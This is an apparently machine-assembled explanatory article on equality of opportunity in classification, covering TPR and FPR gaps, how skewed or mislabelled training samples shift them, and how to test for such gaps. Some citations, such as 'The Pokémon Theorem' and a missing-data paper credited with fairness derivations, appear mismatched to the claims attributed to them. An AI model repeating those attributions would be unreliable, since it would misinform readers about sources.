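# Equality of opportunity when training samples differ across demographic groups

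## What equality of opportunity requires and what a training sample is

In machine learning, equality of opportunity is a standard for judging whether a classifier treats demographic groups fairly. A classifier is a program that uses people's records to sort them into two classes, such as loan applicants who will repay and those who will not. It satisfies equality of opportunity when people who merit the favourable outcome have the same chance of receiving it, whichever group they belong to. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced the standard in this form.

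A developer builds a classifier from a training sample, which is a set of records of people whose outcomes are known. A learning algorithm fits a rule that predicts those outcomes from the other information in the records. The people in the sample are usually far fewer than those the classifier will be applied to, and often rather different from them. An inequality between groups can therefore come from how the records were gathered, from differences between the groups that any faithful set of records would show, or from both.

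### Reading the rates off a table

Suppose a lender could see, for every applicant, both its classifier's decision and whether the applicant would really repay.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 84 | 62 |
| Would repay, refused | 16 | 38 |
| Would default, approved | 5 | 12 |
| Would default, refused | 20 | 88 |
| All applicants | 125 | 200 |

The true label is whether the applicant would repay, and the predicted label is the classifier's prediction. "Positive" means the label value 1, which here stands for repaying. A positive label is not necessarily a good outcome; in a fraud detector, it stands for fraud.

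The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of truly positive people whom the classifier marks positive. It is 84% in group A (84 of the 100 people who would repay) and 62% in group B (62 of 100), a TPR gap of 22 points. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of truly negative people whom the classifier marks positive. It is 20% in group A (5 of 25) and 12% in group B (12 of 100). The base rate is the share of a group whose true label is positive, which is 80% in group A and 50% in group B.

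Most classifiers compute a score for each person, then predict positive for everyone whose score passes a cut-off, called the threshold. American lenders commonly use a credit score of 620 as the threshold for their better loan rates. Lowering a threshold produces more true positives and more false positives, so the true positive rate (TPR) and the false positive rate (FPR) rise together.

### The criterion and its stricter relative

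Write Y for the true label, Ŷ for the predicted one and G for the group. Equality of opportunity is the condition

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = B),

which says that the TPR is the same in both groups. Equalized odds adds the same condition for people whose true label is negative:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = B).

The lender in the table fails both. Hardt and colleagues proposed equality of opportunity as a relaxation of equalized odds for cases where the positive label brings an advantage. In lending, it requires that people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one in every group, but it doesn't constrain how the lender treats people who would default. It usually costs the lender less than equalized odds because it imposes fewer constraints.

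"Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning" argues against two ideas that were in wide use when it was written. Many developers hoped to avoid discrimination by withholding the protected attribute (race, sex, religion) from the program. This fails because the other features together tend to reveal it. Researchers had also proposed demographic parity, which requires equal selection rates. A lender, for example, must approve the same share of each group, regardless of how many of its members would repay.

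The table shows what is wrong with parity. The lender approves 89 of the 125 applicants in group A, about 71%. To match that rate in group B, it must approve 142 people, although only 100 applicants in that group would repay. Parity also doesn't require the lender to find those 100. A lender could satisfy it by selecting carefully in one group and almost at random in the other, and Hardt and colleagues point out that this can happen without malice when the lender has little training data on one group. A perfect classifier would approve 80% of group A and 50% of group B, which violates parity. But it always satisfies equality of opportunity and equalized odds, because its TPR is 100% and its FPR is zero in every group, whatever the base rates.

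The three quantities fix the selection rate exactly:

selection rate = FPR + base rate × (TPR − FPR).

For group B that is 12% plus half of 50 points, or 37%. If the lender gave group B the error rates of group A, its selection rate would rise to 52%, and the remaining 19-point gap between the groups would come entirely from the difference in base rates. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) uses this identity to bound the error of any classifier that satisfies equalized odds when base rates differ. If the lender also demands equal selection rates, the TPR must equal the FPR, so approval gives no information about who will repay. At least 38% of the decisions for these 325 applicants would then be wrong, the same share as if the lender approved everybody.

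The conflict disappears when base rates are equal. *The influence of missing data mechanisms and simple missing data handling techniques* (2025) derives the selection-rate gap in that case as a weighted average of the TPR gap and the FPR gap, so equalized odds implies equal selection rates. The converse is false, because a TPR gap favouring one group can cancel an FPR gap favouring the other, and an auditor who compared only selection rates would miss both gaps.

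### Who pays for poor prediction

With no fairness constraint, a lender whose score is inaccurate for a small group will reject many applicants from that group who would have repaid. Those applicants lose out on loans but can't make the score more accurate. The lender could, but it may gain too little from a small group to justify the effort.

Hardt and colleagues argue that equality of opportunity moves this cost to the decision maker. The lender must approve the same share of good payers in both groups. If its score separates good payers from defaulters poorly in group B, it has to approve more of that group's applicants and absorb the extra defaults. Better data or features would reduce the lender's loss. In a case study of 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, they computed the profit of a lender that makes money on anyone with more than an 82% chance of not defaulting. The lender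 kept 99.3% of the maximum profit with one threshold for everyone, 92.8% under equality of opportunity with a separate threshold for each group, and 80.2% under equalized odds.

These computed profits show that the incentive exists, not that any lender has acted on it. A lender could also comply more cheaply by lowering group A's TPR to 62%, which would satisfy the criterion as fully as raising group B's to 84%. Something similar happened in the case study under equalized odds, where loans were slightly harder to get for people in every group who would have repaid.

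Gajane and Pechenizkiy (2017), in *On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning*, trace the criterion to the philosopher John Rawls's account of equal opportunity and repeat Richard Arneson's older objection that this account can't deal with stunted ambition. The TPR has the same limitation because it counts only people whose label is already positive. It leaves out someone whom bad schooling kept from ever becoming creditworthy. Hardt and colleagues offer the criterion as a way to find and measure problems that need a closer look. They warn that meeting it proves nothing conclusive about fairness, and they insist on a reliable label.

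### When the positive prediction is a burden

The city of Amsterdam built a model to select welfare applications for investigation, with label 1 meaning that an application warranted investigation. A false positive can wrong an applicant who made no error but must still hand over bank statements or receive investigators at home. Treating such applicants equally across groups requires equal FPR, the second of the two conditions above. This is equality of opportunity with the labels swapped, since equal FPR becomes equal TPR when "nothing wrong" is the positive label.

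Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* shows that, among applicants who did not warrant investigation, the city's first model flagged 43.88% of those without Dutch nationality and 25.86% of those with it, a gap of about 18 points. The city had chosen to equalise a different measure, the number of people wrongly flagged as a share of everyone in the group. On that measure the figures were 17.68% and 13.70%, a gap of about 4 points.

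The difference comes from the denominator. The published figures imply that caseworkers judged about 40% of the non-Dutch applicants in the data, and 53% of the Dutch ones, to have done nothing to warrant investigation. Because a smaller share of non-Dutch applicants were blameless, the number wrongly flagged stayed low relative to the whole group, even though each blameless non-Dutch applicant ran a much higher risk of being flagged than a blameless Dutch one. The FPR measures that risk, so it is the relevant number for a blameless applicant.

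### Three sets of people

The target population is everyone to whom the classifier will be applied. The training sample is the set of records from which the algorithm learns. The test sample is a separate set of records that the developer holds back from training and uses to measure the TPR and FPR. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, make the same distinctions and stress that nothing guarantees that the people a model is used on will resemble those whose data was used to develop it.

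Standard learning methods assume that training records are random draws from the distribution the model will face. Zadrozny notes in *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias* that in practice they often aren't, a problem economists already knew as sample selection bias.

The test sample needs as much scrutiny as the training sample, because randomly splitting one set of records gives both parts the same skew. A developer who does this may measure the rates on people who don't represent the population the model will be used on. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by distorting only the training data, from which they removed as much as the whole disadvantaged group.

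### How a sample departs from its population

Names for these departures vary. *A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide* (2024) distinguishes sampling bias, where the sample does not represent the target population, from representation bias, where the sample includes too few people from some part of that population. It notes that the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 24027 classifies both as selection bias. Asking what determined whether a person was included in the sample is more useful than choosing among these names.

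A group is under-represented when its share of the training sample is smaller than its share of the target population. Suresh and Guttag give the example of ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled pictures, of which about 45% came from the United States, 2.1% from India and 1% from China. In the late 2010s, a classifier trained on it did worse on pictures of bridegrooms from India or Pakistan than on those from North America. Suresh and Guttag add that a proportional sample can also contain too few records from a group. If a minority makes up 5% of the population, it gets 5% of the records, which may be too few to learn from. In that case, the sample needs to deliberately include a larger share of the minority, even though the group was not under-represented.

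In **label-dependent sampling**, positives and negatives within a group enter the sample at different rates. Suppose the lender takes every defaulter in group B from its collections files but only half of those who repaid. The sample then holds 100 defaulters and 50 repayers, so the group's base rate of repayment appears to be 33% when it is actually 50%. A model fitted to this sample will underestimate group B applicants' chances of repaying.

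**Selection on features.** A survey run through a smartphone app reaches fewer old and poor people, and a hospital's data on a disease may cover only patients who seemed ill enough for further tests. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) shows that the best possible model for a selected sample is also right for the full population if, once the model's inputs are known, knowing whether someone was selected gives no further information about the label. Selecting people by income meets this condition when income is an input and people of equal income repay at equal rates whether or not they were selected. Selecting people by the label violates it. Even when the condition holds, average performance can differ between the sample and the full population because the mix of easy and hard cases differs.

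Past decisions can affect who is in a training sample. A lender, for example, learns whether people repay only if it approved them. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) and related work call this selective labels. Amsterdam's training data came from past investigations, and more than half of the records were labeled "investigation worthy", whereas the city's earlier manual process flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries.

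### What better sampling leaves in place

Label bias occurs when recorded labels are wrong more often, or in a particular direction, for one group. Changing who is included in the sample does not remove it. Suresh and Guttag imagine an engineer whose smile detector misses more women's smiles. She collects more pictures of women, and performance on women improves. A colleague tries the same thing with a model trained on human ratings to predict job candidates' suitability, but nothing changes because the ratings themselves disfavour women. Using seven datasets, Ceccon and colleagues found that under-representation in training does less harm than researchers generally suppose and that label bias does more, especially when other features reveal group membership.

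Groups can also differ in the population itself. In Adult, an income dataset popular in fairness research, 31% of the men and 11% of the women earn more than $50,000. A perfect sample of a population like that would contain the same difference. Suresh and Guttag use the term "historical bias" for cases where the data are accurate but the state of the world they record is objectionable. A gap in recorded base rates doesn't by itself show whether the groups differ or the data misrepresent them. Crime data, for instance, partly reflect where the police choose to patrol.

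Real differences between groups are enough to violate equality of opportunity, even when the sampling has no fault. The clearest case is the Bayes-optimal classifier, which has the lowest possible error given the available features. Suppose income is the only feature that matters, and in both groups 90% of high earners and 30% of low earners repay. The Bayes-optimal classifier approves high earners and refuses low earners. If 80 of every 100 applicants in group A are high earners, 78 would repay and 72 of those get loans, a TPR of 92%. If 40 of every 100 applicants in group B are high earners, 54 would repay and 36 of those get loans, a TPR of 67%. The FPRs also differ, at 36% for group A and 9% for group B.

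Hardt and colleagues describe the same structure with wealth as the feature, and note that using wealth does not naturally seem discriminatory even though the resulting score fails equalized odds. More records of the same kind would not change either TPR. To raise group B's TPR without approving more people who default, the lender would need a new feature that distinguishes the 18 low earners in group B who would repay from the 42 who would not.

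## How a skewed sample produces unequal error rates

In real data, several causes of a gap act at once and nobody knows the true distributions, so an artificial population is easier to study. Suppose a lender has one number, x, summarizing each applicant's financial history, and half the applicants in each group would repay. Repaying is again the positive label. Among applicants who would repay, x follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. Among those who would default, the distribution is the same except that its mean is −1. Groups A and B start out identical.

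At any value of x, the repayers' curve is e^(2x) times as high as the defaulters' curve. If b is the base rate, the odds that an applicant with that x would repay are therefore

odds = e^(2x) × b / (1 − b).

The rule with the fewest errors approves an applicant when these odds exceed 1. Solving for x gives the threshold

t = ½ ln((1 − b) / b).

If Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, the TPR is Φ(1 − t) and the FPR is Φ(−1 − t). When b = 0.5, the threshold t is 0, so both groups have a TPR of 84% and an FPR of 16%. A learning algorithm trained on enough records that faithfully represent both groups would arrive at this rule.

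### Missing repayers

Suppose the lender's files contain every record from group A and every defaulter from group B, but only one in four of B's repayers, chosen at random. B's base rate in the training sample drops from 50% to 20%. A model that can treat B separately raises B's threshold to ½ ln 4, or 0.69. Among B's real applicants, half of whom would still repay, the TPR falls to 62% and the FPR to 5%.

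The lender might not notice that its error rate in group B has risen from 16% to 21%, because the extra errors are refusals of people who would have repaid, and it never finds out about those. Meanwhile, the default rate among B's approved borrowers drops from 16% to about 7%.

*Learning When Training Data are Costly* (2011) measures this kind of distortion with a ratio, o, which is the number of positives per negative in the training sample divided by the same figure in the population. In the example, o is ¼ for group B. The threshold moves by −½ ln o, whatever the true base rate. If the lender had lost three in four of B's defaulters instead of its repayers, o would be 4, the threshold would be −0.69, and B would have a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 38%. If the lender had lost three in four repayers from both groups, both thresholds would rise by the same amount and no gap would open, although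 both groups would get worse decisions. If it had lost three in four of all B's records regardless of label, o would be 1 and the threshold would stay at zero, though the problems of small numbers described below would remain.

In this example, a high enough x can make anyone creditworthy, so B's TPR shrinks but never reaches zero. It can reach zero when the features are less decisive. *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) describes a case where losing two-thirds of a group's positives makes rejecting the whole group the lowest-error rule.

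Mislabelling repayers lowers a group's TPR more than omitting them does. Suppose the files keep all of B's repayers but record three in four as defaulters. Nobody in group B then appears to have more than a 25% chance of repaying, however high their x, so the lowest-error rule refuses them all. Mislabelling one repayer in five lowers B's TPR to 77%, while omitting one in five lowers it only to 81%. When Ceccon and colleagues relabelled 20% of the high-earning women in the Adult income training data as low earners, the TPR gap between men and women grew from 8 points to 21.

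A clerical error can distort a base rate just as a social process can. COMPAS is a commercial score that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, so here the positive label brings a burden. The news organisation ProPublica compiled a dataset to evaluate COMPAS, and many researchers have since reused it. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had applied a two-year cut-off to people who did not reoffend but not to people who did. As a result, the dataset had 44.3% more reoffenders than it should have, which raised the base rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. In the running example, a change of that size would lower the threshold by nearly 0.2 and raise the TPR from 76% to 82% and the FPR from 10% to 14%. According to the paper, the practical importance of the mistake may be limited. TPR and FPR are each calculated from people with one label only, so the extra reoffenders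 needn't change either rate for an existing score. The risk is greater when someone trains a new model on the dataset.

All of this assumes that the model can treat B separately, either because it has the group as an input or because other features reveal it. If it can't, it has to fit one threshold to the pooled records. With groups of equal size, losing three in four of B's repayers gives a pooled base rate of 38% and a threshold of 0.24. Both groups then have a TPR of 78% and an FPR of 11%, so the gap is gone, but the model now rejects more of A's repayers because of B's missing records. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* shows more generally that when groups differ only in their base rates, any model that ignores group membership has equal TPRs and FPRs across groups, while even the best possible model that uses it generally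 doesn't.

The arithmetic is the same when the sample is faithful and the base rates really differ. If only 20% of B's applicants would repay, a perfect sample also puts B's threshold at 0.69 and its TPR at 62%. *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* (Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker, 2022) raised this possibility about models that label chest X-rays "no finding". A false positive here is a sick patient labeled healthy, and an earlier study had found more of them among young patients. In CheXpert, a large public collection of X-rays, the "no finding" label applied to 15% of White, 14% of Asian and 21% of Black women under 40, compared with 7% of White and 9% of Asian and Black women over 40. The paper argued that differences in base rates and in the make-up of the groups would contribute to the earlier study's result. If a model can infer a patient's rough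 age from the image, it can in effect apply a more lenient threshold to young patients.

### One rule for two groups

Another example restores the missing records but changes group B itself, adding 1 to x for everyone in B so that its repayers average 2 and its defaulters average 0. This could happen if the credit bureau used a more generous formula in the region where most of them live. Within group B, x still separates repayers from defaulters equally well, but the same x now corresponds to a different chance of repaying in each group. At x = 0.5, the chance is 73% in group A and 27% in group B.

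Suppose the lender must use one threshold for everybody. What happens then depends on who is in the training sample.

| Training sample | Threshold | TPR in A | TPR in B | FPR in A | FPR in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost all from A | 0 | 84% | 98% | 16% | 50% |
| Half from each group | 0.5 | 69% | 93% | 7% | 31% |
| Any mix, separate thresholds allowed | 0 for A, 1 for B | 84% | 84% | 16% | 16% |

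Balancing the sample narrows the FPR gap from 34 points to 24, but it widens the TPR gap from 14 points to 24. The balanced sample is therefore worse by the standard of equality of opportunity. It also gives the two groups the same overall error rate, 19%, so a developer who compared only accuracy would miss both gaps.

Who benefits depends on the direction of the shift. Here B's repayers gain from a rule learned on A, and the lender loses money because it lends to half of B's defaulters. If x had been 1 lower for everyone in B, the same rule would have refused half of B's repayers.

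A model that can use group membership removes the gap, as the last row shows. Group B's FPR falls from 50% to 16%, but its TPR also falls, from 98% to 84%. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* found in its simulations that when one rate improved, the other often got worse. Group membership improves the best possible predictions only if people with the same features have different chances of a positive label depending on their group. In American census data, it improved predictions of who had public health insurance for nearly every racial and ethnic group but added little to predictions of who earned over $50,000.

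Group averages alone are not enough to correct such a shift. *When is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable From Unlabeled Evidence?* (Jhawar and Wang, 2026), which studies models that adjust themselves to new, unlabelled data, uses the same pair of bell curves to show why. If group B's mean x is 0.6 higher because everybody's x has shifted by 0.6, the right threshold is 0.6. But the mean would also be 0.6 higher if x had not shifted and 80% of the group's applicants would repay, and then the right threshold is −0.69. Raising the threshold to 0.6 in that second case would cut the TPR from 84% to 66%, when the best rule would have raised it to 95%.

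#### Evidence from chest X-rays

The best evidence that shifted scores are common in practice comes from medical imaging. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) tested 117 chest X-ray models, each of which used one threshold for all patients. They compared race groups by FPR, with a disease sign as the positive label, and by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold. In the running example, it is 0.92 in both groups, and adding 1 to everyone's x in group B doesn't change it.

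None of the 117 models had an AUROC that differed significantly between race groups within either of two American hospitals. The FPR differed significantly in 107 models at one hospital and 54 at the other, with median differences of 12 and 6 percentage points. Groups with a lower FPR also tended to have a lower TPR, as a shift would cause them to. Among patients under 40 at the first hospital, the median model wrongly flagged 13% of clear images from Hispanic or Latino patients and 28% of those from White patients. It detected 50% of true findings in Hispanic or Latino patients and 70% in White patients.

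The study doesn't establish why the scores differ. The absence of a significant AUROC difference also doesn't show that the models rank every group equally well, because some groups were small. At the hospital with the larger FPR differences, the AUROC difference for the median model would have had to be about 0.08 to reach significance, even before correcting for testing many models.

Lotfinia and colleagues also balanced the races in the data used to pretrain some of the networks that turn images into features. The median FPR difference was 9.6 points with those networks and 9.3 with an untrained network. They did not balance the data used to fit the final classifiers, so the experiment provides little evidence about balancing at that stage.

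An earlier study, *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (2021), found the same pattern on a smaller scale. At a threshold meant to give everyone an FPR of 20% for "no finding", Black patients' FPR was 3 percentage points too high in one dataset and 5 in another. Resampling the test sets to even out differences between the groups removed much of this excess, which suggests that the mix of patients caused much of it.

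#### When a group's share matters

If groups A and B have the same distributions, a rule learned entirely from A works just as well for B. This helps explain why under-representation often has so little effect. When Ceccon and colleagues removed every non-white person from the training data for an employment task, the TPR gap stayed at 5 points. In Adult, removing 80% of the women raised the gap between men and women only from 8 points to 9, but removing all of them raised it to 21.

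Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, divided people, images and texts into two groups in many ways, and varied one group's share of the training data from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points while holding the total fixed. A chest X-ray model was just as accurate on older patients when its fine-tuning data contained none of them. A skin-lesion model lost almost 10% of its accuracy on images from one source when it was trained without any images from that source. Neither a group's rarity in the earlier training data nor the model's initial weakness on it reliably predicted which groups would benefit from a larger share. The distance between the two groups in the model's internal representation of the data, which is roughly the size of the shift in the running example, was a better predictor.

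### Too few records

So far the training sample has been large enough to determine the best rule for the data it contains. Now suppose the groups are identical again and the lender fits B's threshold separately, halfway between the average x of B's repayers and the average x of its defaulters. With unlimited records, that threshold is 0. With five repayers and five defaulters, it depends on which ten people are in the sample. Its standard deviation is 1/√n for n records, or 0.32 for ten, so the threshold is more than 0.32 away from zero in about a third of samples. B's TPR is 75% at a threshold of +0.32 and 91% at −0.32. With a thousand records, the TPR would be between 83% and 85% in most samples.

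This variation in the fitted rule from one sample to another is called estimation variance. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) treats differences in this variance between groups as one source of unequal error rates. Estimation variance raises a group's expected error because the best threshold is zero, and moving it in either direction makes the decisions worse. Changes in the TPR also fail to cancel, since raising the threshold by 0.32 lowers the TPR by 9 points, while lowering the threshold by the same amount raises the TPR by only 7. Averaged over all possible samples of ten, B's TPR is 83% and its FPR is 17%.

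One point is a small loss, but real models have many features, and each adds something else to estimate. Give the lender 49 further features that are pure noise, though it doesn't know this, and let it approve applicants who are closer to the repayers' average than to the defaulters' average across all 50. With p features and m records of each label, the expected error is approximately

Φ(−2 / √(4 + 2p/m)).

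If group A has 1,000 records of each label, its error is 16%, just above the minimum. If group B has 25 of each, its error is 24%, which means a TPR of about 76% and an FPR of about 24%. *On the dimension effect of regularized linear discriminant analysis* (2017) proves that the error of such a rule approaches 50% when the features far outnumber the records.

Small samples can also push the rates in a particular direction. Suppose B's 50 records are 10 repayers and 40 defaulters. Ten records give a poor estimate of the repayers' average on the 49 noisy features, so a new applicant who would repay tends to be far from that estimate. Many such applicants are closer to the estimated average for defaulters, which is more accurate because it comes from 40 people. B's TPR falls to about 52% and its FPR to about 11%, even though this rule doesn't use the base rate.

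In *Systematic Bias in Sample Inference and its Effect on Machine Learning*, O'Neill and Costello (2023) argue that bias from small samples explains why models so often predict too few positives for minorities. They examined a decision tree's predictions for more than 70 subsets of the Adult and COMPAS data. A measure of the bias expected from small samples correlated with the actual shortfall in positive predictions at 0.56 and 0.85. These correlations fit their account but don't rule out other reasons why small groups fare badly.

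Even the direction of a gap can be due to chance. *Are fairness metric scores enough to assess discrimination biases in machine learning?* (2023) trained an occupation classifier on repeated samples of different sizes. With 10,000 or 20,000 records, the TPR gap between male and female surgeons went in one direction for most samples and in the other for some. The models trained on 10,000 records predicted only 41 surgeons in the test set, so some of the instability came from measuring the gap rather than from training.

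Fitting one rule to both groups reduces B's estimation variance because the fit also uses A's records. This does no harm when the groups are identical, but when B's x is shifted, it brings back the TPR of 98% and the FPR of 50%. Jhawar and Wang calculate this trade-off for a lender that resets the threshold to the average x of n unlabelled applicants, half of whom would repay. In the running example, the adjustment reduces error only if the shift exceeds about 1.4/√n. That is roughly 0.2 for 50 applicants, so a shift of 1 is well worth correcting but a shift of 0.1 is not.

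### A feature that predicts less well

Finally, let x be less informative in group B. Its repayers average 0.5 and its defaulters −0.5, with the same standard deviation of 1. The best threshold is still 0. Even with unlimited, representative data, B's TPR is 69% and its FPR is 31%, because the two bell curves overlap more. A separate model for B would use the same threshold. The AUROC, which a shift does not change, drops from 0.92 to 0.76. Chen and colleagues call this source of error "noise" and conclude that only measuring additional variables can reduce it without making predictions worse for somebody.

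The loss is greater when the lender is cautious. If it approves only applicants with at least an 80% chance of repaying, applicants in group A need an x of at least 0.69, which 62% of repayers reach. Those in group B need 1.39, which only 19% of repayers reach. The FPR is now lower in B as well, at 3% against 5%, so with a demanding cut-off a weak feature mostly leads to refusals. Missing records also reduce the TPR more when the feature is weak. Losing three in four repayers from the training data moves B's threshold to the same 1.39 and lowers its TPR by 50 points, compared with 22 points when x predicted well.

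American mortgage lending seems to have this problem. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) used credit reports on 50 million people to test how well a widely used credit score predicted default. Measured by AUROC, the score performed 7% to 9% worse for minority and low-income mortgage applicants than for others. Rejected applicants had no mortgage to default on, so Blattner and Nelson looked at whether they defaulted on other debts, such as car loans.

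Blattner and Nelson found that training a separate model for each group hardly changed the difference in accuracy, nor did giving disadvantaged groups more weight in training. This held for simple models and for advanced ones with hundreds of features. Differences in the credit files, such as the number of loans and years of history they covered, explained about half of the accuracy gap. Most of the rest was among people with no past default on file, and they attributed it partly to uneven reporting of defaults and partly to default being harder to predict in some groups. In their simulation of the mortgage market, making the scores equally precise for everyone cut the disparity in approval rates by about half.

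Chest X-ray models may be a medical example. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* found that its models were worse at detecting fluid around the lungs in Black patients, with a lower AUROC in one of the two datasets. This difference remained after resampling, unlike the differences for "no finding". A simple shift in scores can't explain the lower AUROC, which could reflect either too few records or less informative images.

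### Effects on group B compared

The table shows how each problem changes B's rates from the original 84% and 16%, using the lowest-error threshold.

| Problem | TPR in B | FPR in B | Does more data of the same kind help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's repayers missing from the sample (three in four) | Falls to 62% | Falls to 5% | No, because new records from the same source have the same shortage |
| B's defaulters missing from the sample (three in four) | Rises to 95% | Rises to 38% | No, for the same reason |
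| One rule learned from A, with x higher by 1 in B | Rises to 98% | Rises to 50% | Partly: records from B lower its FPR, but they also lower A's TPR |
| Few records from B (25 of each label, 50 features) | Varies by sample; averages 76% | Varies by sample; averages 24% | Yes |
| x predicts less well in B | Falls to 69% | Rises to 31% | No, B needs a more informative feature |

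## Measuring the gap in error rates between groups

In the artificial population, formulas give every group's TPR and FPR. Nobody has such formulas for real applicants, so a developer or auditor must estimate the rates from a test sample. The estimates can be wrong if the sample doesn't represent the applicants, has incorrect labels, or includes too few people.

Before looking at any results, the tester should decide which groups to compare and which type of error causes the harm. A lender should usually be tested for a gap in true positive rates, and a fraud detector for a gap in false positive rates. The tester then draws a random sample from the target population, establishes each person's true label, and runs the classifier at the threshold it will use in practice. From these results, the tester calculates each group's rates and a confidence interval for each gap. A gap at one threshold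 can disappear at another, so results at a threshold of 0.5 are weak evidence about a system that runs at 0.8.

### Testing on the right people

A test sample split off from skewed records has the same skew, and the damage depends on what the tester measures.

For the lender whose files lack a random three in four of group B's repayers, the held-out records still give B's true TPR of 62%, because the TPR uses only repayers and the remaining ones are typical. But these records contain four defaulters for every repayer, and the model is good at refusing defaulters, so B's overall error rate appears to be 11% when it is really 21%. Group A's is 16%, so a lender that compared overall error rates would wrongly conclude that the model served B better.

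The measured TPR is also wrong if the missing repayers are not typical. Suppose the lender keeps no record of small loans repaid on time, and everyone in group B with an x below 0.69 got a small loan. Everyone in B on file below that point is then a defaulter, so the model learns to refuse them all, and B's true TPR is again 62%. But every repayer from B in the held-out records has an x above 0.69, so B's measured TPR is 100%. Since A's TPR is 84%, B appears to be 16 points ahead when it is actually 22 points behind. The lender could not discover this from the held-out records alone. It would have to trace a random sample of past borrowers, including those with small loans.

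Wrong labels can similarly distort the measured gap. If the files record one in five of B's repayers as defaulters, B's true FPR is 10%, lower than A's 16%. But the FPR measured from the held-out records is 22%, because approved repayers wrongly labelled as defaulters count as false positives. It is often worth getting better labels for a test sample than the training data have, such as by adding a second investigator's opinion or a longer follow-up. When past decisions determined whose outcomes are known, estimating the error rates requires special methods.

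### How many people the test needs

The standard error of a TPR gap is

√[ TPR_A (1 − TPR_A) / n_A + TPR_B (1 − TPR_B) / n_B ],

where n_A and n_B are the numbers of truly positive people tested in each group. The 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either side of the measured gap. For the FPR, the same formula applies with truly negative people.

With 50 positives in group B, a measured TPR of 62% has a standard error of 6.9 points, so it is uncertain by about 13 points either way. If group A has 100 positives and a TPR of 84%, the 22-point gap has an interval from 7 to 37 points. Testing ten times as many people from A would only narrow the interval to between 8 and 36 points, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from B.

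Smaller gaps need far larger samples. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of size d at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs about

n = 7.85 × 2p(1 − p) / d²

positives in each group, where p is the approximate TPR. For a 5-point gap near a TPR of 80%, that is about 1,000. If only 7% of people are positive, the tester needs labels for some 14,000 people per group. Halving the gap quadruples these numbers. With 50 positives per group, the test would detect a 5-point gap about one time in ten, so finding no significant gap would mean very little.

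A tester who wants to show that two groups have nearly equal rates should check that the whole interval lies within a tolerance chosen in advance. With 1,000 positives per group, the interval extends about 3.5 points either side of the measured gap. If the tolerance is 5 points, a measured gap of 1 point would support concluding that the true gap is within it, but a measured gap of 2 points would not.

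The formula fails when a group has no errors, because it gives a standard error of zero. In that case the upper end of the 95% interval is roughly 3/n, so a fraud detector that flags none of 60 innocent people could still have an FPR of 5%.

#### Oversampling small groups

If group B makes up 10% of the population, a simple random sample needs 140,000 people to include 14,000 from B. Drawing 14,000 from each group gives the same precision for B with only 28,000 people. This doesn't bias the TPR or FPR, because each rate is calculated within a single group. Only figures that combine the groups, such as overall accuracy, need weights to restore the groups' real proportions.

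Sampling more heavily from people with high scores is riskier. Suppose investigators check everyone whom a fraud detector flags and one in twenty of the rest. They find 60 frauds among the flagged and 2 among the others, so the raw TPR is 60 out of 62, or 97%. But each of those 2 stands for 20 people, and weighting them accordingly removes the bias and gives 60 out of 100, or 60%. The weighted estimate still depends heavily on a few records. Finding one more fraud among the unflagged would lower it to 50%, and finding one fewer would raise it to 75%.

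### Comparing many groups

A classifier can have similar error rates for men and women, and for each ethnic group, but a high error rate for the women of one ethnic group. Detecting this requires measuring error rates for each combination of groups, and the samples shrink quickly as more attributes are combined. For example, two sexes, three ethnic groups and four age bands make 24 combinations.

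Small groups also produce large gaps by chance. If ten groups all have a true TPR of 80% and the tester has 50 positives from each, the gap between the highest and lowest measured TPR will average about 17 points. With 1,000 positives each, the average gap is still about 4 points. Reporting only the largest gap therefore exaggerates the problem.

Significance tests have the same problem. Twenty independent comparisons at the 5% level have a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" gap when none exists. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. With twenty comparisons, this nearly doubles the required sample, from about 1,000 positives per group to 1,900. Choosing a few comparisons in advance, based on who is likely to be harmed, requires a smaller sample than correcting for all of them.

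Some statistics come out better for larger groups, even when only two groups are compared. In *Towards Unraveling Calibration Biases in Medical Image Analysis*, Ricci Lara, Mosquera and colleagues (2023) found an example in skin cancer detection. They studied calibration, or whether scores match real frequencies, so that 30% of the lesions given a score of 0.3 are malignant. Their Brazilian dataset had about 20 times as many images of light skin as of dark skin. Over 25 splits into training and test data, several calibration measures were significantly worse for dark skin. The differences disappeared when they cut the light-skinned test group down to the size of the dark-skinned one.

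Expected calibration error, the most common measure of calibration, is calculated by sorting people into bins by score, taking the absolute difference in each bin between the average score and the share of positives, and averaging these differences. Because absolute differences can't cancel out, chance alone produces a positive error, which is larger in small groups. For a perfectly calibrated model with evenly spread scores and ten bins, the measure averages about 0.10 with 100 people and 0.02 with 2,000.

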